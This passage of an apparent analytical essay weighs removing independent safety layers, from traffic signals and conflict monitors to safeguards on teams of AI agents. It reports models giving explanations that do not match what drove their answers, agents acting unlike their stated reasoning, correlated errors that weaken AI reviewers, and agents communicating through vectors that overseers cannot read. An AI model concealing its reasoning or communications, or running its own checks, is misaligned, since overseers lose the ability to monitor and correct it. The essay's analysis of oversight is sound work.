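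Neglect can outweigh the benefit of a new layer. For example, a layer that fails once in 1,000 demands might get a backup that fails once in 10. If nothing else changes, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if the people who maintain the first layer relax and it begins to fail once in 50, both fail together once in 500, which is twice as often as the first layer originally failed alone.

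Extra layers also raise more false alarms. When either of two monitors can stop traffic, they are less likely to miss a danger, but each adds its own unnecessary stops. These stops cause delays and can be dangerous in a busy system, as in the San Francisco blackout. Traffic lights delay drivers every day, and at the quiet junctions in Philadelphia they apparently caused more crashes than they prevented.

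Keeping layers independent can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used separately written programs in the flight controls of several airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing's reason was that the software engineers would have had to talk less with the engineers who designed the aircraft's systems, and those conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements.

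### When removal would lower expected harm

The arguments on both sides fit into one comparison. It uses these quantities:

- r is the number of dangerous coordination failures per year.
- q is the share of those failures that the safety layer does not stop.
- H is the average harm from a failure that nothing stops.
- C is the harm that the layer itself causes per year, including delay.

The first and third may change if the layer goes, so a subscript 1 marks their values with the layer and 0 their values without it. Removal lowers expected harm if

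r₀H₀ < q r₁H₁ + C

If removal would not change r or H, this becomes

(1 − q) r H < C

In words, the layer should go if it causes more harm than it prevents. The condition does not favour either side in advance. Removal is easier to justify when the coordination system is very reliable (small r) or when the layer shares most of the system's faults (q close to 1), because the layer then prevents less harm.

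At a junction with 20,000 vehicles a day, or 7.3 million a year, a signal that delays each vehicle by 4.5 seconds would cause about 9,100 hours of delay a year. If people would accept 90,000 hours of delay to prevent one serious crash, the signal's delay is equivalent to about 0.1 crashes a year. This example also assumes that the signal would stop 90 percent of dangerous coordination failures, that each failure it doesn't stop causes one serious crash, and that delay is its only harm. Removing the signal then lowers expected harm only if dangerous failures happen less often than about once in nine years, or once in 66 million crossings. If a typical failure did as much harm as 3.25 crashes, the limit would be once in 29 years.

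These inputs are illustrative, and different ones could change the limit a lot. C is the easiest quantity in the condition to measure, because delay and crashes at existing signals occur every day. But its value depends on how many hours of delay people consider equivalent to a crash, which is a moral and political judgement.

The other terms are harder:

- The rate r is low in any system worth considering, so a trial may contain no dangerous failures at all.
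- The share q has to come from the occasions when coordination has already failed. The layer's record on ordinary days may say little about those occasions, because they are likely to be the difficult ones.
- The harm H depends mostly on rare, large accidents, such as a pile-up or a software fault that affects a whole city.
- The difference between r₀ and r₁ depends on behaviour. Engineers might take more care once they know that nothing stands behind their system, as Sagan's argument suggests, or commercial pressure might lead them to shrink the safety gaps.

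The delays a traffic signal causes are visible in every queue, but nobody sees most of the crashes it prevents, so a comparison based only on what is easy to count will tend to favour removing the signal.

### Why short tests cannot rule out rare failures

A trial with no failures is still useful evidence, but it supports less than people may expect. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5 percent:

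(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ 3/n

A system that has completed 1,000 trials without failing may still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, the limit rises to 4.6 in 1,000, so Littlewood and colleagues say that about 4,600 failure-free trials are needed to support a rate of one in 1,000. Testing on this basis is practical for modest targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England completed about 46,000 trials, the number needed to support a rate of one in 10,000.

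In the junction example, showing that the dangerous failure rate is below one in 66 million crossings would take about 197 million crossings without such a failure. That is 27 years at one junction or one year at 27 junctions. A large trial could do this, but no trial of signal-free crossing described so far comes close. The usual standard for catastrophic failures in airliners is no more than one in a billion hours. Testing software to that standard in the same way would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no statistical test can establish reliability at that level before a system enters service.

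The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. A year of driving in dry weather provides little evidence about driving in snow. A software update may introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and colleagues say the cautious approach is to restart the count after each change. Companies that update their vehicles every few weeks would rarely build up a long record for any one version. Fixing the common faults also doesn't remove the rare ones. In a study of large IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the faults found were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

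Testing layers one at a time does not establish how often they fail together. About 3,000 failure-free demands on each of two layers are enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each. Multiplying these rates gives the joint failure rate, one in a million, only if the layers fail independently, which is the point in question. Supporting that joint rate directly would take about 3 million failure-free demands on both layers together.

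Keeping a separate layer in place makes the evidence easier to collect. Each time the layer intervenes, it reveals a coordination failure that might otherwise have caused a crash, so engineers can estimate r while people remain protected. They can estimate q by deliberately introducing faults, much as Washington State's technicians test conflict monitors with simulated conflicts, although these tests cover only the faults that engineers thought to include.

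## Who needs to read the safeguard, and the rules for removing it

An independent safety layer can work without being visible from the street, as the conflict monitor does. A road authority could go further and replace a junction's lamps with a separate computer that has its own cameras and stops every vehicle when coordination fails. If that computer were reliable enough, it would meet most of the requirements of defence in depth. But nobody on the street could see whose turn it was, and some people need that information much more than others do.

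### Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers without radios

A pedestrian at a signal-free intersection has no reservation and receives no messages. She can learn little from watching the vehicles when they routinely pass one another a fraction of a second apart. Carmakers and researchers have therefore tried exterior displays that use lights, symbols or words to show whether a vehicle will give way.

*External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (de Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019) asked 28 people in virtual reality to hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Displays on approaching cars that were giving way made them feel safe for more of the time. *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, 2017) tested displays on a real van and found that people still relied mainly on familiar cues such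 as the van's distance.

Those old habits may protect people when a display is wrong. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people each cross a road 50 times in a room-sized simulator. A display on the car normally lit up only when the car was giving way. On two crossings it lit up but the car kept going. The first time this happened, 35 percent of the participants walked onto the road.

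People may take more risks in a simulator, where no car can hurt them. Even so, a small error rate could matter in a large city. If pedestrians met cars with such displays 10 million times a day, and the display wrongly showed that the car would give way once in every 100,000 meetings, there would be 100 false signals a day. At the rate in the experiment, 35 people would step out in front of a car that was not stopping each day.

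A bad experience doesn't seem to make people careful for long. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) showed faulty displays to some of their 18 participants. Trust fell sharply after a false message but recovered quickly.

A car's display also depends on the software that drives the car, so it has the same weakness as a dashboard fed by the system it is meant to check. It shows one car's plan but nothing about the next lane. It doesn't help blind pedestrians, who already object to streets where they have to negotiate by sight.

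US regulators have proposed a more modest signal, which Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reported in October and Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes in detail. A steady cyan lamp would show that the automated system was driving and that nobody inside was expected to watch the road. It would not show whether the car was about to stop, which avoids the false promise in the simulator experiment. But the lamps would be optional, so a car without one could be either automated or human-driven.

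Cyclists and drivers of older cars have a similar problem to pedestrians, but less time to solve it because they are already moving. For them, a light at the junction has an advantage over any signal on a vehicle because it shows one signal for the whole approach and does not depend on which company built the nearest car.

### Police and firefighters

Emergency workers need to see what state a junction is in and be able to change it. If a hidden monitor has stopped all the traffic, a firefighter on foot can't tell this from a lull, when vehicles could start moving again at any moment. With a flashing light and a switch in the cabinet, emergency workers can check and change the junction's state without calling a vehicle company. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers who had to call one spent much of their time on hold.

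Signals also help emergency crews get through. Ulcinaite (2026), in *When seconds count*, reported on a Detroit test of technology that turns lights green ahead of fire trucks. A reservation system could also clear the way, perhaps faster, because Dresner and Stone's request message already identifies emergency vehicles. But a red light also stops drivers who have no radio and have not heard the siren.

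### Investigators, courts and residents

After a crash at a traffic light, investigators can compare what witnesses saw and cameras recorded with the timing plan held by a public agency. At a signal-free intersection, they may need to know which car had reserved the south-east tile between 10.7 and 11.0 seconds. No witness could tell them, but they could find the answer in the manager's log, which would be more precise than anyone's memory of a green light.

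A company with something to lose may hold the log. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. The company later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Investigators therefore need an independent record more than they need lamps. A public authority could reduce this problem by receiving a sealed copy of every log as vehicles cross.

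Courts also have to decide whether a person should have acted differently. It is fair to blame a driver for ignoring a red light she could have seen, but much harder to blame her for crossing during a half-second reserved for someone else when nothing on the street showed the reservation.

Residents may object to how a junction shares out priority even when nobody gets hurt. Anyone can time a walk signal and complain to the city that it is too short for an older person. Reservations make unequal treatment easier to introduce and harder to notice. *Auction-based Autonomous Intersection Management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) simulated junctions where vehicles bid for priority on their passengers' behalf, and the system added its own bids to help traffic flow and protect people with less to spend. Someone waiting at the kerb could not tell that the order depended on money.

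To settle such disputes, residents would need the city to publish the priority rules and the average wait for each approach, including pedestrians' waits. Traffic lights alone would not be enough, because residents can't see the software behind an actuated signal either, and LIDSA's priority classes could work just as well with ordinary red and green lights.

### A fourth light for human drivers

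Researchers at North Carolina State University propose adding a fourth light to the usual red, yellow and green traffic signal, for what they call the white phase. The light comes on when enough automated vehicles approach a junction, and those vehicles arrange the crossing order by radio. Human drivers follow the car in front, stopping or crossing when it does. When too few automated vehicles are approaching, the signal goes back to red, yellow and green.

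*Joint optimization of vehicle-group trajectory and signal timing* (Niroumand, Tajalli and colleagues, 2020) described the first version, in which one central computer did all the calculations. At each step, it chose a light for each group of lanes and planned the automated vehicles' paths. It planned only a limited time ahead and recalculated as traffic changed.

*White Phase Intersection Control through Distributed Coordination* (Niroumand, Hajibabai and Hajbabaie, 2022; journal version February 2023) distributes control of the intersection among the vehicles. Each automated vehicle sends the others its planned path, receives theirs, and revises and resends its own to avoid collisions until the plans are compatible. The vehicles also vote on the signal timing, and the system uses the workable timing with the most votes. According to NC State's *Researchers Propose a Fourth Light on Traffic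 Signals*, distributing control makes the system less likely to fail when the radio link to the traffic light is slow or interrupted.

A later version added pedestrians, who follow the usual walk and don't-walk signals. NC State's *New Traffic Signal Would Improve Travel Time for Both Pedestrians and Vehicles* gives its results. The table shows the range of simulated reductions in delay for each version.

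| Version | Compared with an ordinary actuated signal | Compared with the same kind of coordination without the fourth light |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, central computer | 19.6–96.2% | – |
| 2023, shared among vehicles | 40.2–98.9% | 3.2–94.06% |
| 2024, with pedestrians | – | Up to 14.7% |

Coordination provides most of the early benefit, and the fourth light adds very little. If the two lowest figures for the 2023 version describe the same traffic, coordination with ordinary lights would have reduced delay by about 38 percent, and the fourth light would have raised this to 40 percent. NC State reports that the white phase reduces delay by 3 percent when a tenth of vehicles are automated and by 10.7 percent when three-tenths are. The first author gave Traffic Technology Today a less favourable figure of 10 percent when half of vehicles are automated. The difference may come from the traffic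 volumes tested. Fuel use fell by 1 percent with a tenth of vehicles automated and by 13 percent with nine-tenths.

The largest gain from the fourth light was also much smaller when the model included pedestrians. The simulations differed in other ways, but pauses for pedestrians probably explain some of the change.

The white phase is only partly legible to a driver. She can see that automated vehicles are in charge, but she has to rely on the car in front to know whether she may go. If that car makes a mistake, she would repeat it by following her instructions, whereas at an ordinary signal she could see the red light herself.

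The lights would also lose independence, because the vehicles they are supposed to control would help set their timing. Hajbabaie told Traffic Technology Today that during this phase, automated vehicles would operate much as they would without signals. If two crossing streams of traffic can both have a white light, a conflict monitor's diode card has to allow that pair, so it can no longer keep those streams apart.

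To protect human drivers, the designers allow a reaction time of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and the signal returns to its ordinary colours if the gap between a human-driven car and the automated vehicle ahead grows too long. But the simulated human-driven cars are connected by radio, so an old car without that connection could still be a problem. Ghosh and Parisini (2022) point out this limit in a white-phase design and propose a system in which human-driven cars need no connection.

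It is unclear whether drivers would understand the light. CBS News' *New kind of traffic signal is confusing Massachusetts drivers* reported a study in which 25 percent of drivers ran the red light on an unfamiliar type of pedestrian beacon. Some would have run an ordinary red light too, so confusion may not explain all of the violations. Hajbabaie expects educating the public to be the hardest part of introducing the white phase.

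The colour has not been decided. Hajibabai would prefer to reprogram existing lamps to show a new pattern, which would be cheaper than adding a lamp. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Self-driving cars could lead to a fourth, white traffic signal* mentions flashing red and green lights as an alternative. That would be risky because flashing red already has another meaning.

In 2023 the team planned to move from model cars to a driving simulator and then to its own full-size automated vehicles, and it suggested ports for a pilot. Fortune (2024) described tests with model cars small enough to hold. Linternaute's *Ni rouge, ni jaune, ni vert* (2026) reported that nobody had tested the system on a road by October 2026. In December, Johnsen's *Vil innføre nytt trafikklys* (2026) described the version with pedestrians. No date for a road trial appears to be public. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by FOX 10 Phoenix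 warned cities against spending too early on automated-vehicle equipment, which may prove unnecessary.

### Would it help if vehicles talked in plain language?

Another proposal is to make the radio messages themselves readable. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that vehicles should exchange ordinary sentences, such as "I'm yielding because I detected a stalled car", instead of sensor data or the internal codes of neural networks.

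The engineering case for having vehicles exchange sentences is reasonable. A sentence about an unsteady cyclist on the right shoulder takes less than 100 bytes, while the camera images and laser measurements it is based on would take megabytes. Vehicles from different manufacturers often cannot use one another's internal data, but they could all read the sentence. A sentence can also include an intention and a reason, which a list of nearby objects leaves out.

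Gao and colleagues also expect language to make coordination more transparent, but the case for this is weaker. A pedestrian without a device cannot receive a radio message in any language. A person in a car could receive it but would rarely have time to use it. The cyclist message has 15 words and takes nearly 4 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 52 metres. At a busy junction, ten or more vehicles might be sending messages at once.

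Engineers and investigators could still read the messages later, but the messages would be useful only if they described what had actually determined the vehicle's movements. Language models can give reasons that did not produce their answers, as Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

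Those models are old, and newer ones may give better explanations. The vehicle's design can also create the gap. If a language model writes the message and separate code sets the speed, as LIDSA's fixed code does, the message may accurately describe the model's choice and still be wrong about what the car does next.

Engineers can test for this by replaying a crossing with the cyclist removed from the sensor data and checking whether the car still slows down. If it does, the cyclist was not the reason, or at least not the only one. They could also compare each stated intention with the braking and steering that followed. Passing such tests on many recorded crossings would make the messages much better evidence after a crash. They still would not be a safety layer, because nothing would stop a vehicle from acting differently from what it announced.

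*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications and finds that coordination based on large AI models lacks safety guarantees that anyone can verify in real time in open traffic. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and prepared test data. Hu, Fang and colleagues think language can help make plans easier to inspect, but that separate planning and checking software should keep control of anything critical to safety.

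### How a US city removes a traffic signal

American traffic engineers already have a procedure for removing signals, and it assumes that removal is sometimes right. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's edition of the national manual, warns that unjustified signals can cause excessive delay, disobedience and more rear-end collisions. If an engineering study finds that a signal is no longer justified, and the city decides to remove it, the city should:

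1. decide what will control traffic afterwards;
2. clear anything that blocks drivers' view of the junction;
3. tell the public about the study;
4. flash or cover the signal for at least 90 days, with stop signs or other suitable devices in place;
5. remove the signal if data from that period confirm that nobody needs it.

The city may leave the poles, cabinet and cables in place for further study, which makes the decision easy to reverse. These steps are guidance, so engineers can depart from them with good reason. But under a separate, binding rule in the California chapter, nobody may turn off an operating signal without arranging temporary control by traffic officers, stop signs or another signal.

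Some states add requirements. MoDOT's *902.2 Traffic Control Signals (MUTCD Chapter 4B)* requires public notice in Missouri, for example through news releases, hearings or visits to the people affected. It also requires the signal to flash for 30 days and then stay covered for 60. The *Delaware Administrative Code* recommends a sign at the junction announcing that the signal is under study for removal.

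This procedure is written for junctions where changes in traffic have ended the need for a signal, so it would not easily fit a city that wanted to replace signals with coordination. At a busy junction the need would remain, and a different system would have to meet it. FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023) defines traffic control devices as things that communicate with road users through colours, shapes, symbols, words, sounds or touch. A radio reservation probably does not meet this definition, so it could not serve as the replacement device.

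A white light would count, but the manual prohibits devices it does not include unless FHWA approves an experiment. Only the public agency or toll authority that runs the road can request an experiment, so a vehicle manufacturer cannot.

The manual is cautious about mixing human and machine readers. Its chapter on automated vehicles, which TxDOT explains is advisory, advises agencies to consider both. A firmer rule, according to Maryland DOT (2024), is that any code a sign carries for machines must be invisible to people and must not make the sign harder to read. This protects human readers, but a driver could not tell if the hidden code and the visible sign disagreed.

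### The duty to obey signals

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which applies in most of Europe but not in the United States, requires road users to obey traffic lights unless a police officer instructs them otherwise. Dresner and Stone's mixed design, which lets automated vehicles cross on red when the intersection tiles in their path are free, would conflict with this duty unless the lights gave those vehicles a separate signal.

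Without the lights, the convention's default rule would still apply. Where traffic keeps to the right, drivers must give way to vehicles coming from the right. An intersection manager that let the car on the left go first would be instructing vehicles to break that rule, so a country would have to change its traffic law as well as its junctions.

Newer rules for automated driving mostly hold vehicles to existing duties. A draft global regulation that a United Nations working party approved in January 2026 requires manufacturers to present a safety case and vehicles to follow local traffic rules. Since July 2026, the California law that set the 30-second limit for answering emergency workers has also let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Neither specifies when coordination is good enough to replace a signal.

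### Testing coordination in stages

The steps for removing a signal could be adapted to fill that gap. The table gives one possible version.

| Existing step | Equivalent for coordination |
|---|---|
| Engineering study | Run coordination in the background while the lights still control traffic, and count the times it would have let vehicles conflict |
| Choice of replacement | Specify an independent monitor and a visible fallback, such as stop signs |
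| Public notice | Publish the priority rules and expected waits, including pedestrians' |
| At least 90 days with the signal flashing or covered | Cover the lamps, keep the cabinet ready for use, and introduce faults deliberately |
| Removal if the data support it | Remove the lamps at that junction only, and repeat the tests after major software changes |

Running coordination in the background is safe, but it cannot show how drivers and pedestrians would react. The covered-lamp stage can show this, but it would also be the first stage at which a coordination failure could hurt someone, so the independent monitor would have to be working before that stage began.

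Ninety days is too short to measure rare failures. A junction with 20,000 vehicles a day would have 1.8 million crossings in that time, less than 1 percent of the 197 million needed in the earlier example. Ordinary crash counts would not help much either. A junction that averages four crashes a year has a 37 percent chance of none in a given three-month period, even if nothing has made it safer.

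Ninety days is enough for the existing procedure because the replacement stop signs are familiar, have a long record elsewhere, and stay the same after the trial ends. Vehicle software could change several times during the trial, and the city would have to decide which updates were large enough to uncover the lamps and restart the trial.

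## Groups of software agents and external safeguards

Companies that use AI agents face a similar decision about which safeguards to keep. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Some agents work in groups. In a purchasing department, one agent might look for suppliers while a second negotiates prices and a third pays the invoices. If the agents do this well, requiring a manager to approve every purchase may seem pointless.

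### Software counterparts of traffic signals

| Road safeguard | Counterpart for agents | What can make the counterpart independent |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | Approval step | A person outside the group decides |
| Diode card in the conflict monitor | Spending limit | The bank enforces it from its own record of payments |
| Locked signal cabinet | Access permissions | The operating system or cloud provider refuses the request |
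| Lamps that everyone can see | Readable log | A separate program records the actions |
| Flashing red | Trading halt | The exchange imposes it on every trader |

Each of these safeguards loses its independence if the agents run it themselves. A spending limit that exists only in the agents' instructions depends on the agents following them, but a bank can refuse a payment whatever the agents do. A log that agents write about themselves has the same weakness as a dashboard that gets its data from the system it is meant to check.

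The comparison with roads is limited because a car that brakes usually ends up in a safe state, while a software action may be impossible to stop or reverse. Nobody can recall a file that an agent has published, and halting agents halfway through moving a database may do more damage than letting them finish. Safeguards often have to intervene before an action starts, and engineers have to work out what a safe stop would be for each task.

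Agents' tasks are also open-ended. Oregon's diode card covers all 120 pairs of signal channels, but nobody could list every pair of actions that might conflict when agents run a business. Simple limits on quantities still work. A bank can enforce a $5,000 daily limit without knowing what the agents are buying, though the limit won't stop a $50 payment to a fraudster.

If a group of agents rejects someone's loan application, that person may not know that the agents exist, whereas a pedestrian can at least see the junction. Readable logs mostly help supervisors and auditors, who would have to pass the information on to the applicant. The agents may also all be copies of one model, so the agent that checks a plan may miss the same errors as the agent that made it.

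### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated traders have been reacting to one another in financial markets for years. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It begins with a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

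According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program sells slowly in a quiet market and faster when volume rises, even if volume rises only because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by trading among themselves, it sells 3,600, although no new investor has come to buy them.

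High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, traded this way. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 pm, a fixed rule at CME Group's exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The rule guards against cascades of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. According to the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and buying interest increased. Prices stabilized and began to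 recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51.

The pause mainly gave new buy orders time to arrive. It worked from outside the traders' programs, applied to all of them, and did not require any of them to detect the danger. It did not depend on human judgement either, because five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything.

It is unclear how much of the recovery the pause caused. CME Group (2010) says the pause ultimately led to the rally, but CME was describing its own system. The pause began just as the E-Mini reached its low for the day, and prices that have fallen so fast may rebound without a pause. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

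The pause also covered only one market. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their values moments earlier, according to the official report. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

The official account left out a possible cause. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. Such orders resemble the false vehicles that cause a traffic signal to plan for a nonexistent queue.

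### When a halt speeds up selling

A trader who expects a trading halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell during it, which pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China began halting share trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. The limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had reason to sell as soon as trading reopened. On 7 January the index reached both limits within half an hour of the market opening. Regulators suspended the rule that day, its fourth trading day in effect.

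Investors in China also had other reasons to sell, so this case is not conclusive. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to isolate the effect of the halt. In the model, a halt makes prices more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the price that triggers it. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash and found that traders changed their behaviour in anticipation of them. The pauses helped the market find appropriate prices, but volatility increased afterwards.

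This is a drawback of legibility. Traders can see when a limit at a published percentage is close and hurry to trade before it takes effect, while a pause that depends on the orders waiting at the exchange is harder to predict. A monthly spending limit might similarly lead purchasing agents to place orders early as the total approached it. Slowing them down gradually would give them less reason to rush.

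### How teams of language models fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when language models work together on programming, mathematics and general office tasks. The researchers collected 1,642 records of these teams at work in seven software frameworks. Between 41 and 86.7 percent of attempts failed, depending on the framework.

Six experts read about 150 of the records and identified 14 kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled samples separately until they agreed closely. A language model labelled the full set. In a test sample, it found 77 percent of the failures that the experts had marked. The table shows how the failures divide.

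| Type of failure | Share | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%) |
| Problems between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Approving wrong output (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one case, an agent managing a phone had information about the required username format but did not send it to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not request it and kept trying to log in with the wrong username. Both agents may have been capable of the task, so testing each one separately would probably have missed the problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes more generally that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole system.

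The failure rates are out of date because most of the teams used GPT-4o and other models far weaker than those of late 2026. The types of failure may stay relevant for longer. In a team that imitated a software company, the agent playing the product chief could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percent without changing the underlying model. This change added an approval step, though both roles used copies of the same model.

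Newer studies find failures that are hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without an error signal, and that language models asked to identify the cause may disagree. In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticized one another's answers suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents late in a chain stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

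Such patterns could serve as warning signs, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a list of them for early detection. But the list draws on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same signs appear when a team succeeds, and therefore how many false alarms they would cause.

Designers have responded in opposite ways. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) moves record-keeping, stopping and verification into fixed code and leaves only the reasoning to the language model. It claims that this eliminates the design and checking failures, which make up more than two-thirds of all failures. But its percentages match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal place, so they are probably not a new measurement.

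*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead proposes improving reliability by adding agents and using their consensus. Like other kinds of voting, this does not help with mistakes that most of the agents share.

### Different models, same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which may limit the benefit of using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

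Models from the same company made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

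similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of ten-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64 percent and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.4 percent, so they would agree on about 64.4 percent in total. If they agree on 80 percent instead, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.44. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

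Suppose one agent makes 1,000 mistakes, and a model from another company with 90 percent accuracy reviews them. If the reviewer's errors were independent of the agent's, it would be wrong on 100 of these questions and confirm about 33 of the mistakes by chance. If the questions are hard, and the reviewer is wrong on 400 of them and gives the same wrong answer as the agent 60 percent of those times, it would confirm 240. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

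Some similarity between agents helps them coordinate. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues trained two copies of a language model on different countries' driving conventions. The pair failed to make way for an emergency vehicle much more often than two copies of the original model did. A company can use similar agents to help them coordinate and still check them with something quite different, such as fixed code or a bank's payment limit.

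### Messages that people cannot read

Most teams of language models communicate in ordinary text, but each model represents information internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. One agent has to turn its vectors into text one word at a time, and the next agent has to turn that text back into vectors. Sending the vectors directly avoids both steps.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent the previous agent's working memory instead of text. Compared with teams that used text, these teams were about four times as fast, produced 71 to 84 percent less text, and were up to 14.6 percent more accurate across nine sets of test problems. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connected different models through a small network that converts one model's memory into a form the other can use. This was about twice as fast as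 communicating through text.

However, nobody can read the vectors that one agent sends another. Another model could translate them into sentences, but a mistranslation would look like a genuine message. The first method is also simplest when all agents have the same internal structure, which encourages companies to use copies of one model, and copies share more mistakes than different models do.

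Losing agents' readable messages matters less than it first appears, because few people read them. The records that Cemri and colleagues' experts studied averaged more than 15,000 lines. At ten words a line, one record would take about ten hours to read. The messages may also mislead readers, since an agent acted differently from its stated reasoning in 13.2 percent of the failures. Readable messages are still useful for investigating a particular failure and for automatic checks that search every message.

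### An automatic check in place of approval prompts

People who supervise agents can also stop paying attention. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, the company made an automatic check the default for many customers. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users had approved 97 percent of the permission requests.

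A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automatic check, a language model that classifies commands as safe or dangerous, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

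The published figures are detailed enough to show how the two kinds of check overlapped:

| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the automatic check alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5 percent of those that it missed. Commands that were difficult for the automatic check were apparently difficult for people too, so the human check was least effective on the commands for which the company needed a second check.

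This supports replacing routine approval, but the test may underestimate reviewers who have something to lose. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a mistaken approval had no consequences. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents work longer without interruption. In its own data, users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People seem to review larger decisions more carefully, which is an argument for fewer approval steps.

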